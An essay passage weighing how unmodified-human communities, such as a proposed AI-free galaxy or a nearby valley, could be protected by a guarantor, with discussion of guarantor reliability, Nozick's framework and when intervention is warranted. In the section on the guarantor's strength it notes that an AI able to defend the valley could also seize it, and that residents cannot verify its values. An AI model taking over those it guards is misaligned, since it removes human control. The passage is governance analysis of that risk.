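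The proposal to set aside a galaxy for unmodified humans works quite well as a test, since anyone who thinks it asks too much must explain why a benevolent superintelligence couldn't spare a galaxy. But the galaxy would be useless as a reference point. kh suggests it might be so distant that its people could see nothing of the rest of the universe. In that case, the rest of the universe would eventually be unable to see them either, and nobody could compare the two, ask for a second opinion or return.

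Children born there could not leave, because their parents would have chosen for all their descendants. A ban lasting 100 or 1,000 years, which kh also considers, would help only those born near its end. A commenter objected for a different reason, fearing that humanity would split into a million or a billion galaxies according to how much AI each person could stand. The commenter wanted to shield people from AI they didn't want while keeping them in reach of everyone else, an arrangement closer to the valley.

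### The guarantor has to be stronger than the rest

kh concedes in a footnote that the system enforcing the ban would probably have to stay more capable than the galaxy's people for ever, because otherwise they could eventually build an AI it couldn't stop. The "AGI-free" galaxy would therefore contain an extremely capable AI whose only job was to keep out of human life. It would also have to make many fine judgements, such as when a person who keeps adding artificial parts to their brain has become an AI.

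The valley's guarantor could have an easier task because residents are allowed to repeal their own rules, so nobody has to force them to stay unmodified. But the guarantor would still need its own AI to hold off companies and governments that use AI, and if it were strong enough to do that, it would also be strong enough to take over the valley.

A state has the strength to protect these communities, but Kulveit and colleagues argue that states may stop needing to please people. A treaty body is harder for one government to capture, but it would have to ask its members for police. An AI system might follow its instructions for longer than any government has kept a promise, if its makers got the instructions right and nobody altered the system, but residents could not check either condition.

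Even a fairly reliable guarantor may not be reliable enough. If it had a 1 percent chance of failing each year, it would have only about a 37 percent chance of lasting a century. To have a 90 percent chance of lasting that long, its yearly risk would have to be about 0.1 percent. Communities would also need all six guarantees together, since land doesn't protect them from a virus and money doesn't help if a court won't hear their case. If each guarantee had a 90 percent chance of holding, and they failed independently, there would be only about a 53 percent chance that all six held.

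Dividing the job would help. One body could hold the fund, another could guard the boundary, and a foreign court could hear complaints about both. They would still share some weaknesses, since the same AI companies might supply all three.

The promises should also be simple enough for residents to check without AI. They can see whether the payment has arrived, whether the boundary markers have moved, and whether last year's leavers got what they were owed. They can't check whether an AI system still has the right values, so the arrangement should depend on that as little as possible. If a check fails, residents need to be able to report it to someone who has a reason to act, which is another argument for keeping the city interested in the valley.

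### When may the guarantor step in?

On kh's terms, outsiders would never interfere with the galaxy, even if its people turned fascist, ran a vast system of torture or were about to kill themselves with an engineered virus. Some variants would let AI do more, such as preventing unwanted deaths or looking after a democratic system, but kh finds these frightening because each would change how human life unfolds.

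Robert Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) offers a less severe model. Nozick, an American philosopher, thought no single society could suit everyone, so the best arrangement would be a framework in which people could found, join and leave communities of many kinds. A community could impose rules that a liberal state could not, because its members would be free to leave. A central authority would stop communities from attacking one another, settle disputes between them and enforce each person's right to leave. Nozick saw that children were a problem, because they would somehow have to learn what else the world offered even if their parents objected.

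Strict non-intervention makes some sense for a galaxy that nobody can leave and whose disasters can't spread, but not for a valley an hour from the city. If somebody there were growing a dangerous virus, the guarantor would have to stop it without waiting for the proof that the Fillmore judges wanted, because a virus may do its harm faster than dirty washing water does. The evidence required should fall as the possible harm gets larger and harder to reverse. In exchange, any emergency power should lapse within weeks unless an independent court renews it.

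Nozick's model needs only a little strengthening to deal with abuse inside the valley. The guarantor should act when residents kill or enslave someone or stop an adult from leaving, or when a child faces death or serious injury. It should leave alone practices that outsiders merely dislike, such as plain schooling, arranged introductions or a church that expels people who buy a phone. It should intervene in an expulsion only if the person would lose their home, since that would make refusing AI a condition of having somewhere to live.

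The guarantor also has to find out about abuse without watching everyone, because constant surveillance would put AI into every home in the valley. Children who spend some months outside before making any binding promise could talk privately to an adult there. A human nurse or inspector could also visit every household once a year, though they would miss some cases, as inspectors do everywhere.

When they do find abuse, the response should target whoever is responsible. If a father beats his daughter, that is a reason to remove him, not to close the valley's school or bring in AI tutors. Outsiders who want the land, or who have always thought the residents backward, will be tempted to treat one crime as proof that the whole community has failed. A court that gains nothing if the valley closes should therefore decide how to respond, and some of its judges should be unmodified people from other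 communities.
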